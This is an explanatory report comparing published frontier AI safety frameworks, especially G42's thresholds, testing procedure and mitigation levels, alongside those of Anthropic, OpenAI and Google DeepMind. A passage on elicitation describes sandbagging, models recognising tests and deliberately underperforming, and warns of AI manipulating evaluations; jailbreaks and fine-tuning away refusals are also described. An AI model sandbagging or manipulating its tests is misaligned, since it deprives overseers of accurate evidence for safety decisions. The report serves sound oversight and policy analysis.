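# Corporate frontier safety frameworks: deployment mitigation levels, governance boards and third-party audits

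## What a frontier safety framework is, and who has published one

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. These risks include help with making biological weapons, automated attacks on computer networks, and AI research that runs faster than people can supervise. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Under all three, the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and the results determine which safeguards it must have in place before work on the model continues.

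OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons show the sequence. They appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. OpenAI first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Testers then use capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most the model can do by prompting it in different ways, training it further or giving it tools. Without elicitation, a test can understate the danger, because a model that fails a plainly worded question may answer it after a little extra training. If the model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards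 sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", the safeguards must work during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model. Some safeguards, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access, make a released product harder to misuse. Others are security controls that protect the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, grades the two kinds separately, in four deployment mitigation levels and four security mitigation levels.

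Some developers now place checks well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's employees and use by outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI tightened these controls after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It concluded from the incident that isolating a highly capable model in a closed test environment is not enough to contain it. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably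 safe in a given use.

### The Seoul commitments and the spread of frameworks

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first company policy in September of that year. The wider spread began on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

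Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Signatories agree to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and state what they will do if a model reaches one. They commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The text also covers internal accountability, openness to outsiders, and continued investment in the ability to meet these commitments.

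The wording leaves most of the judgement to the companies. Each company decides whether the remaining risk stays below thresholds it has set, although "trusted actors" such as its home government should help set them. It must tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its models and its adherence to its framework, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so. Signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons. The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments.

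Four more companies joined later. A comparison of the lists indicates that they were Magic (a start-up that builds coding models), the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the list was extended on 7 February 2025.

Most frameworks appeared around the French deadline. In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three detailed policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 and December 2025 editions each listed twelve. According to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not addressed severe risks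 in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

The defensible figure for late 2026 is at least twelve companies, unless any have withdrawn their frameworks. The number has more likely risen than fallen, because publication is no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Counting documents instead of companies would give a different figure. According to Aesop Academy (2026), a secondary source, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 29 May 2026 to show how its practices correspond to the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

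### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 comparison breaks the frameworks down into nine common elements. The companies also include Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
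| Model weight security | Measures against theft of the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of dangerous capabilities | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release because safeguards are not ready | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model for the same reason | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
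| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When, and how often, it will test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the framework | 12 | None |
| Updating | How it will revise the framework | 12 | None |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 contain all nine elements. Amazon's has eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and NVIDIA's five each, and Cohere's four.

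Every company promises deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and future updates. Fewer make promises that could stop a project, or promise to test a model's full capabilities, even though the thresholds depend on such tests. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI were among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul, and so agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop a model at all. On METR's reading, none of the four included a condition for halting development in its framework.

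METR checks whether a framework contains wording for each element, so an element can be present but weak. It defines three of the elements (elicitation, accountability and updating) as "intentions". Microsoft, G42 and xAI all count as having capability thresholds, but their wording differs. Microsoft grades a model's capability in each risk area as low, medium, high or critical, and describes each grade. G42 gives one description per area. Its biology threshold is a model that enables someone with only introductory experience to develop a biological weapon, or that helps design a novel and much more damaging one. xAI requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark. That figure is easier to check than a description, but it measures how often the model answers, which depends on its refusal training as well as its knowledge.

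METR says it does not endorse the substance of the documents it indexes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies also revise their frameworks, so comparisons can go out of date. METR's table covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but a later copy of the index, METR's *Published company policies*, lists version 3.1. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all in METR's group of six, had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

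### G42 as a test case

G42 calls itself a technology holding group, working in fields from molecular biology to space exploration. It has joined OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SoftBank and Cisco in Stargate UAE, a data-centre project. In the press release announcing its framework, G42 (2025) listed Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm among its partners, but named neither its owners nor the models the framework covers. Knowing the owners would help readers judge who could overrule the people in charge of safety, and a list of models would show whether the framework covers anything G42 builds or distributes for another developer.

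G42 signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published its framework on 6 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, helped draft it. METR had proposed the concept, and it later compared G42's text with those of other companies, which is a reason to treat the nine-out-of-nine result as a description of contents rather than an independent verdict.

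G42's online summary of the framework covers capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, the two sets of mitigation levels, a Frontier AI Governance Board, and an annual transparency report on how the company has applied its policies. G42 planned to introduce these in three phases. The first six months were for governance structures and basic security, the next six for scaling up safeguards and monitoring, and the time after that for continuous improvement and outside collaboration. Counting from publication, the third phase began in February 2026.

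G42's announcement was in places stronger than its actual commitments. The press release presented autonomous decision-making as a third area with thresholds, while the online summary lists autonomous operation only as a potential future addition. The release also advertised "independent audits", and Cabral's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation* reported that G42 would undergo external audits. The more detailed wording in the release promises internal governance audits and annual external reviews. An external review can be any examination by outsiders, however narrow, whereas a third-party audit requires an independent body to examine non-public evidence against stated criteria and reach a stated conclusion.

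G42's framework is informative because G42 is not among the developers of the most capable models. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a strict reading, a developer that trails the leaders may have no model to which its commitments apply, however complete its framework. It may also go for years without crossing a threshold, so the public will see no delayed release or emergency safeguard that shows the framework in use. The evidence has to come from routine activity: whether staff run the tests, the board meets, the annual report appears and an outsider has examined the records.

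A company far from any threshold gives up little by carrying out these activities. Neglecting them would count heavily against G42's framework, but carrying them out would not show whether G42 would hold back a profitable product. Other developers are in a similar position, and METR has drafted an example framework for companies that have not reached the frontier.

### Six questions for any framework

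The nine elements outline what a framework contains. To judge whether the framework could constrain a company, a reader needs answers to six questions.

1. What triggers it? The answer should identify the models covered, the capability that matters and the test result that counts as reaching the threshold. "Could facilitate" a threat, a phrase in G42's initial list of hazardous capabilities, leaves the company to decide when the moment has come.

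2. What must the company then do? A named safeguard with a required standard of performance is a stronger obligation than a promise of "appropriate" measures. The framework should also say whether work stops while the safeguard is missing.

3. Who decides? At G42 the governance board oversees compliance. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In either case it matters whether the people who decide can stop a release, and whether they answer to those who want it to go ahead.

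4. Who checks? A company can examine itself, invite outsiders to look at part of the work, or submit to a third-party audit.

5. What does the company publish? Besides the framework itself, there may be a periodic transparency report and, for each model, a system card that gives the test results and the safeguards applied. Readers should look for reports that came out on time and for the reasons behind any omissions.

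6. What happens on a breach? G42 gives its board the task of investigating and mitigating non-compliance, which leaves the company to deal with its own failures. A regulator, a court or a customer with a contractual right could impose a cost from outside. Without one, a commitment is binding only if the company keeps it on an occasion when it would otherwise have acted differently.

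## Capability thresholds and the tests that decide when safeguards are required

METR reproduces the wording of G42's two capability thresholds. The biological threshold has two parts: "enabling" someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, and helping to design novel weapons with "substantially greater potential for damage". G42 says a model could enable a beginner by, for example, giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. The cybersecurity threshold is "automating powerful cyber offensive operations against unsecured or secured targets", where this could cause critical damage. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, G42 has no threshold for automated AI research.

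The clause about novices is close to what larger developers use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), six members of that industry association had slight variations on one biological threshold, which a model meets if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to create biological threats. Each developer still has to decide how much help is significant. It also needs a baseline, because a determined novice can already learn a good deal from textbooks and search engines. OpenAI measures against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023, but G42's definition has no baseline. Fixing the year prevents a developer from excusing a more dangerous model because everyone else's tools have improved too, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline may become too inflexible.

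On paper, G42's cybersecurity threshold is broader than OpenAI's High threshold because it includes attacks on unsecured targets. OpenAI's threshold covers models that can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. G42 must still decide which operations are "powerful" and what damage is "critical".

### G42's two stages of testing

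G42 promises to evaluate its models throughout their lives, starting with preliminary evaluations that consist of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with scored answers. Some benchmarks are G42's own. Others are open-source, such as LAB-Bench, which Anthropic has used in its biology testing, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

G42 then compares its model with one from another organisation. If its model does worse on the relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside model "evaluated to be definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its model is also below the threshold. Scores on G42's in-house benchmarks do not count towards this presumption.

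G42 commits to in-depth evaluations if the preliminary evaluations "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". These will include eliciting the model's capabilities through prompting, fine-tuning and tools, partly to overcome its refusals. A model built to produce Arabic or Hindi "may be tested in those languages", but G42 does not require this.

Starting with cheap tests makes sense for a company behind the leading AI developers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such companies, begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. In-depth testing can involve biosecurity specialists or an uplift study, in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. A developer learns little by paying for such testing when its model is clearly weaker than one that others have already examined closely.

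### An example with invented scores

Suppose G42 chooses two open-source biology benchmarks to test two new language models. It compares the new models with an outside model that evaluators have judged definitively below the biological threshold. The models, benchmarks and figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Laboratory troubleshooting | Virology questions | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
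| Reference model | 48% | 41% | None |
| Model A | 39% | 35% | G42 presumes it is below the threshold |
| Model B | 57% | 38% | G42 tests it in depth |

Model A scores lower than the reference on both benchmarks, so G42 can stop testing it. Model B scores higher on one and lower on the other. The rule does not cover split results, but on a cautious reading G42 can stop only if a model scores lower on every relevant benchmark, so Model B would need further testing.

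In the in-depth evaluation, testers fine-tune Model B so that it stops refusing, connect it to a search tool and allow it several attempts at each question. Its troubleshooting score rises from 57% to 71%. This is a better estimate of what the model can do, but no score can directly establish whether the model is "enabling" a person with introductory biology. The testers therefore run an uplift study. With Model B, 9 of 30 novices produce a plan that experts consider workable, compared with 3 of 30 novices who have only a search engine. G42 would have to decide whether tripling the success rate meets its definition when most novices still fail.

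Model A's result is also less reliable than it looks. Suppose the troubleshooting benchmark has 100 questions, and Model A refused 20 and answered 39 of the other 80 correctly, for a score of 39%. If it had answered all 100 with the same accuracy, it would have scored about 49%, just above the reference model's 48%. G42 discusses elicitation after describing in-depth testing, so that passage most naturally applies to the in-depth stage. If G42 runs the preliminary benchmarks without elicitation, refusal training alone could bring a model under the presumption.

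### Where the presumption can go wrong

The result depends on the reference model, and G42 does not specify who must have judged it. The evaluator could be a government institute, an independent laboratory or the company that sells the model, and may have used a different threshold. For instance, a test of whether a model helps novices does not show that it falls short of G42's clause on designing novel weapons. The verdict can also go out of date, because prompting methods and tools keep improving. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. G42 would need to confirm that an old verdict still meets its demanding standard of "definitively below".

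Benchmarks can also miss the relevant ability. The Frontier Model Forum lists five kinds of evidence that a model may have reached the shared biological threshold: generating or assessing ideas for a threat, helping to acquire materials, helping with design, helping with release, and carrying out biological research autonomously. A virology quiz covers little of this. It is even less informative about biological design tools, models built to design molecules such as proteins. G42 acknowledges that less research exists on evaluating these tools and commits to developing measures for them over time.

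Similarly, a model built for Arabic may do badly on an English benchmark, qualify for the presumption and never reach the stage at which G42 might test it in Arabic. Also, if the reference model's training data contained the benchmark questions, its score will be too high, and more G42 models will fall below it.

If G42 or one of its customers later fine-tuned a cleared model on specialist biology or hacking data, the earlier test score would no longer describe it. G42's promise to evaluate models throughout their lifecycle should cover this, but the company doesn't specify how often it will retest or what would trigger a new test. Other developers are more specific. OpenAI lists opening a model to fine-tuning and releasing its weights among the changes that can prompt a new assessment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning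 and other elicitation improvements.

Since G42 wrote the rule, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped being usable as examples of systems "definitively below" the biological threshold. Anthropic has applied stronger biological safeguards to its relevant models since May 2025, and OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. G42 therefore has to use older or weaker references. If it does, the rule will become stricter as G42's own models improve, because fewer of them will score below the last model that evaluators cleared.

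However, the comparison works in only one direction. If a G42 model outscores one already under stronger safeguards, G42 would not presume that it has reached the threshold, but would test it in depth and then decide. G42 would close this gap if it applied the stronger safeguards to such a model unless in-depth tests ruled the capability out.

G42 could show that it uses the procedure by publishing the name of the reference model, who evaluated it and when, the benchmarks, both models' scores and refusal rates, and the date of any retest after fine-tuning. These facts would help an attacker little. An outsider could use them to rerun the open-source benchmarks on any publicly available model and check whether the presumption applied.

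### Elicitation in practice

A promise to elicit a model's capabilities means little unless the company also describes how much effort it will make. METR quotes OpenAI's commitment to test with the most capable settings, the best available software for planning and tool use, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights, since anyone who downloads them could fine-tune the model too. Microsoft scales its elicitation resources to those of the attackers it has in mind. G42 lists elicitation techniques but sets no comparable standard of effort.

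Companies can fail to use even basic testing methods. A 2024 review, kept in the changelog of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026), found that some evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in steps) or best-of-N sampling (taking the best of several attempts). Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated capabilities as a result. It had also finished its latest evaluations three days late. Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic reported them. The company also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that this would prevent rushed work.

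More capable models may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during evaluations. G42's list of techniques does not mention sandbagging, so it leaves unclear how the company's testers would notice it.

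### How other developers set the trigger

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The newer Frontier Governance Framework uses largely the same wording for the upper two of its three tiers for cyber and biological risks.

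Before release, OpenAI compares a model's results with performance levels it set in advance. It says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold but cannot establish that it has, so it also considers expert testing and other evidence before making a "holistic judgment". OpenAI calls its cyber tiers measurable, but it defines them in words and does not give the scores that would indicate each tier.

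Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes critical capability levels from tracked capability levels. At a critical level, a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked levels capture significant risks at lower capability. The framework has tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, automated AI research, and misaligned models, but so far has only critical levels for cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

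Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a critical level, and sets alert thresholds that the model should reach first. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff conclude that it is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company's response may include changing the threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly calibrated, but it also allows the company to relax a threshold that its model has just crossed. To tell the difference, an outsider would need the old and new thresholds and the reasons for the change.

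Anthropic now has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that could help people with basic technical training, and the other covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. The third threshold concerns misaligned AI systems with extensive access in high-stakes settings, and the fourth concerns the automation of research in fields that affect international security. None corresponds directly to G42's cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

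Anthropic's research threshold has two numerical tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if models replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled in speed if that happens in one year. Outsiders would need the company's internal figures to apply this calculation.

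Magic's trigger is far simpler. If one of its models exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. Anyone with access to the model could check the score. But coding skill is only an indirect sign of danger, and exceeding 50% triggers further tests rather than immediate safeguards.

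The table compares these designs. METR's comparison is the source for G42, Microsoft and Magic.

| Developer | What prompts closer testing | What decides whether the model has reached a threshold | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Preliminary tests that cannot rule out a hazardous capability | In-depth evaluation against a written definition | The presumption, if G42 named the reference model and benchmarks |
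| OpenAI | Results at performance levels set in advance | Holistic judgement of all the evidence | Whether results reached those levels, if OpenAI published both |
| Google DeepMind | A first release, or a later version with materially greater capability | Early warning evaluations and further analysis | Whether an assessment accompanied a new model |
| Anthropic | No specific test fixed in advance | The company's analysis of each threshold | The published reasoning, but not a pass mark |
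| Microsoft | A leading-indicator test during and after initial training, before release and at least every six months | A deeper assessment, graded from low to critical | Whether the tests took place on time, if Microsoft published the dates |
| Magic | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench | Evaluations that Magic must develop | The score, with access to the model |

Magic's trigger is the easiest to verify, followed by Microsoft's timetable. G42's presumption could be almost as easy to verify as Magic's, since it also relies on public benchmarks, but only if G42 disclosed what it had compared. A limit that is easy to check can still be lenient. For example, xAI accepts a model for release if its dishonesty rate is below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure.

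### Can a company justify a threshold without a pass mark?

The main defence of qualitative thresholds is that the science of evaluation is immature. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it rewrote its policy, reported that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

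A fixed score set too low could lead a company to restrict harmless models, while one set too high could let dangerous models through. The Frontier Model Forum considers a single evaluation unlikely to settle whether safeguards are required, and finds it unclear which combination of evidence would. Microsoft says its qualitative levels allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing.

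The objection is that a company can then decide for itself whether it has crossed its own line, and it bears the burden if it has. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the document is not much of a commitment and barely describes the evaluations, which readers have to look up in system cards. The developers concede part of this. Google DeepMind expects that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

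The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to let one score decide, but a weak reason to keep the tests, preset performance levels or elicitation methods private. It also means many results will be unclear, so companies need a default for handling them. Anthropic and OpenAI both report having applied safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI used the same standard in August 2026 to assess the cyber capabilities of its model Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Outsiders can check at least in part whether a company follows this default, because a company that admits it cannot rule out a crossing should then apply the stronger safeguards.

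G42 has such a default only for its preliminary tests, where uncertainty leads to closer examination. In the in-depth evaluation, it commits to assessing whether the model has met the threshold but does not specify what happens if the evidence remains mixed. In the invented example, G42 could classify Model B either way and still claim to have followed its procedure.

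## Deployment mitigation levels and how to check that one has been met

If G42 concludes that Model B, from the invented example, has reached the biological threshold, G42's deployment mitigation levels (DMLs) set how well the product must resist misuse. Its security mitigation levels (SMLs) set how well the company must protect the model's weights from theft.

METR reproduces the standard that G42 sets for each deployment level, and the online summary of G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* gives examples of the measures. The levels are as follows.

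| Level | Models covered | What the product must withstand | Measures in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DML 1 | Minimal hazardous capabilities | Nothing beyond ordinary misuse | Basic safeguards |
| DML 2 | Capabilities that need focused monitoring | A determined actor using jailbreaks | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering, detection of unusual behaviour |
| DML 3 | Models approaching significant capability thresholds | Sophisticated attempts at jailbreaking or other misuse | Red-teaming, phased rollouts, adversarial testing |
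| DML 4 | High-stakes models with critical functions | Concerted attempts with support from state programmes | "Maximum safety protocols" |

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In red-teaming, testers try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. A phased rollout releases a product to a small group before everyone else.

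DML 2 has the most specific standard, which is that even a determined actor should not be able to "reliably elicit" advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or use the model to automate powerful cyberattacks. The standard also covers misinformation campaigns, fraud and illicit images, none of which appears in G42's two capability thresholds. It applies to the whole product, so a model that is easy to jailbreak can still meet it with a good external filter.

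The higher levels are harder to interpret. "Determined" describes an attacker's persistence and "sophisticated" describes skill, so it is unclear how much harder DML 3 is to meet than DML 2. G42 could have specified a budget, a number of hours or a level of expertise for each. Two of the three measures listed at DML 3, red-teaming and adversarial testing, find weaknesses but do not stop anyone from exploiting them. G42 would also need both at DML 2 to know whether a determined actor would fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that G42 defines its deployment measures in detail for the first three levels but not for the fourth.

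### The security levels

| Level | Models covered | Who must fail to steal the weights | Measures in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SML 1 | Minimal hazardous capabilities | Nobody in particular | None, and open-source release is possible |
| SML 2 | Capabilities that need controlled access | Malicious individuals and organisations, including criminal, terrorist and state-sponsored ones | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
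| SML 3 | Models approaching hazardous capabilities that could help state programmes | Attackers making concerted attempts with state support | Encryption, multi-party access controls, zero-trust architecture |
| SML 4 | Not specified | Attackers making concerted attempts with state support | "Maximum security measures" |

Multi-party access control means no employee can open the weights alone. In a zero-trust architecture, the system checks every request for access, even those from inside the company's network.

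SML 3 and SML 4 have almost the same standard. Read literally, SML 3 is slightly broader, because it covers "key algorithmic secrets" as well as the weights, while SML 4 covers only the weights. On that reading, a company that met SML 3 would also meet SML 4.

SML 2 is also demanding for a level that G42 calls "intermediate", since theft by a state-sponsored organisation should be "highly unlikely". On paper, this exceeds what Anthropic and Microsoft set out. The ASL-3 Security Standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the stronger of the two security standards it had defined in detail, covered state-sponsored programmes only when they used broad, untargeted techniques. Microsoft's high-risk models need protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Access controls and simulated attacks are unlikely to be enough to keep out a capable state, so meeting SML 2 would take far more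 than the measures in the summary.

G42 scored 90% for describing its security standards in words, the highest of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. But the study scores only whether a commitment is present, so a company can score highly with a standard it could never meet. Google DeepMind scored 75% on the same criterion but did better than G42 on measurable security standards, because it refers to the security levels of RAND, an American research organisation. Version 3.0 of its framework recommended level 2 for models that reach its thresholds for biological or cyber risk, and level 4 for those that can fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind said the whole industry would have to adopt level 4.

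### Which level a threshold requires

G42 describes both sets of levels as "mapped to the Frontier Capability Thresholds", but its online summary does not show the mapping. There are two reasons to think that a model at one of the current thresholds needs DML 2. First, the description of DML 2 covers biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, the subjects of G42's two thresholds. Second, G42 says it will define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches an existing one, and that the new threshold will require stronger safeguards, for example DML 3. This makes sense only if the existing threshold requires less than DML 3.

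The description of DML 3 suggests the opposite. If models "approaching significant capability thresholds" need DML 3, a model that has reached one should need more than DML 2. The most likely explanation is that "significant" refers to the more advanced thresholds that G42 has yet to write. In that case, G42 does not yet tie DML 3 or DML 4 to any capability it tests for. G42 could resolve this by publishing a table that lists each threshold and the two levels it requires.

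G42's clause about more advanced thresholds suits a company behind the leading developers, which has little basis for setting detailed standards for models it may not build for years. But G42 would then write the next standard when it already had a powerful model and, probably, staff who wanted to release it. Google DeepMind also leaves some of this work until later, saying it may choose specific mitigations only when a model reaches a capability level. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a stricter default for models at the Critical threshold, which was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. G42 could similarly hold back a model's release until it had defined the next threshold and tested the model against it.

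### Restrict or pause

G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary deployment mitigation level (DML), and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security mitigation level (SML).

People misuse a model through their access to it, so limiting access reduces the danger. Theft is a danger even if the company never releases the model, and further training makes the weights more dangerous if they are stolen.

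However, G42 does not define "restricted", which could mean keeping Model B off the market, selling it only to vetted laboratories or blocking its answers on virology. Amazon's commitment is clearer. If its safeguards cannot adequately reduce the risk, it will not deploy the model until it has added better ones. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold.

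A pause in development also doesn't stop an intruder from stealing Model B's existing weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy suggested keeping the weights on an isolated network as an interim measure, and required the company to delete them if no interim measure was adequate. It also prohibited training other models of comparable or greater capability in the meantime. G42's rule applies to "the model", so on a literal reading G42 could pause Model B and begin a similar Model C under the same weak security.

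The rule also depends on what counts as "cannot be achieved". A company whose filter is six months late can argue that it will achieve the level eventually. The rule would be easier to enforce if the restriction or pause began when G42 found that a model needed a mitigation level and lasted until G42 showed that it had met that level.

DMLs apply only to products "deployed externally", so they do not cover an employee's misuse of a model inside G42. Google DeepMind similarly limits its misuse mitigations to external deployment, but it also requires mitigations for high-risk internal use of models that can accelerate or automate AI research.

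### Why deployment safeguards depend on security

G42 defines its deployment mitigation levels on the assumption that nobody has breached the security of its development environment. Magic gives the reason in its own policy, where it says the effectiveness of its refusal training and monitoring is "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession".

The measures at DML 2 and DML 3 do little to prevent misuse by someone who has stolen the model's weights. Monitoring, prompt filters and the detection of unusual behaviour run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. A phased rollout controls who can use the company's service, which a thief does not need. Refusal training is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it, and G42's testers plan to use it to overcome refusals in their in-depth evaluations.

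A high DML therefore offers little protection if the SML is too low. With DML 3 and SML 1, Model B could resist misuse by a sophisticated customer, but a moderately competent intruder might steal the model and use it without its safeguards. When a company announces only one level, readers would need to ask for the other to judge how well the model is protected.

A mitigation level has to be checked separately in each place where a copy of the weights is stored. If G42 or a partner installs a model in a customer's data centre, the level G42 achieved on its own servers does not show how well the model is protected there. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how its models would meet the deployment and security standards in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ.

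### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights removes the same protections as theft of the weights would. G42's summary mentions potential open-source release only at SML 1. This implies that G42 should publish weights only for models with minimal hazardous capabilities, which need no more than DML 1.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes three arguments that a safety case for an advanced model can use. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In a control argument, it shows that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability. In an alignment argument, it shows that the model is unlikely to attempt something harmful.

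For misuse of an open-weight model, a developer can safely rely only on the inability argument, because users can remove the safeguards and retrain the model to cooperate. The developer's capability tests must therefore include fine-tuning. They also need a margin for error, because the developer cannot recall the copies if better tools later bring the model over a threshold. G42 presumes that a model is safe if it scores below an outside reference model, which is a weak basis for such a release unless G42 has also tested a fine-tuned version.

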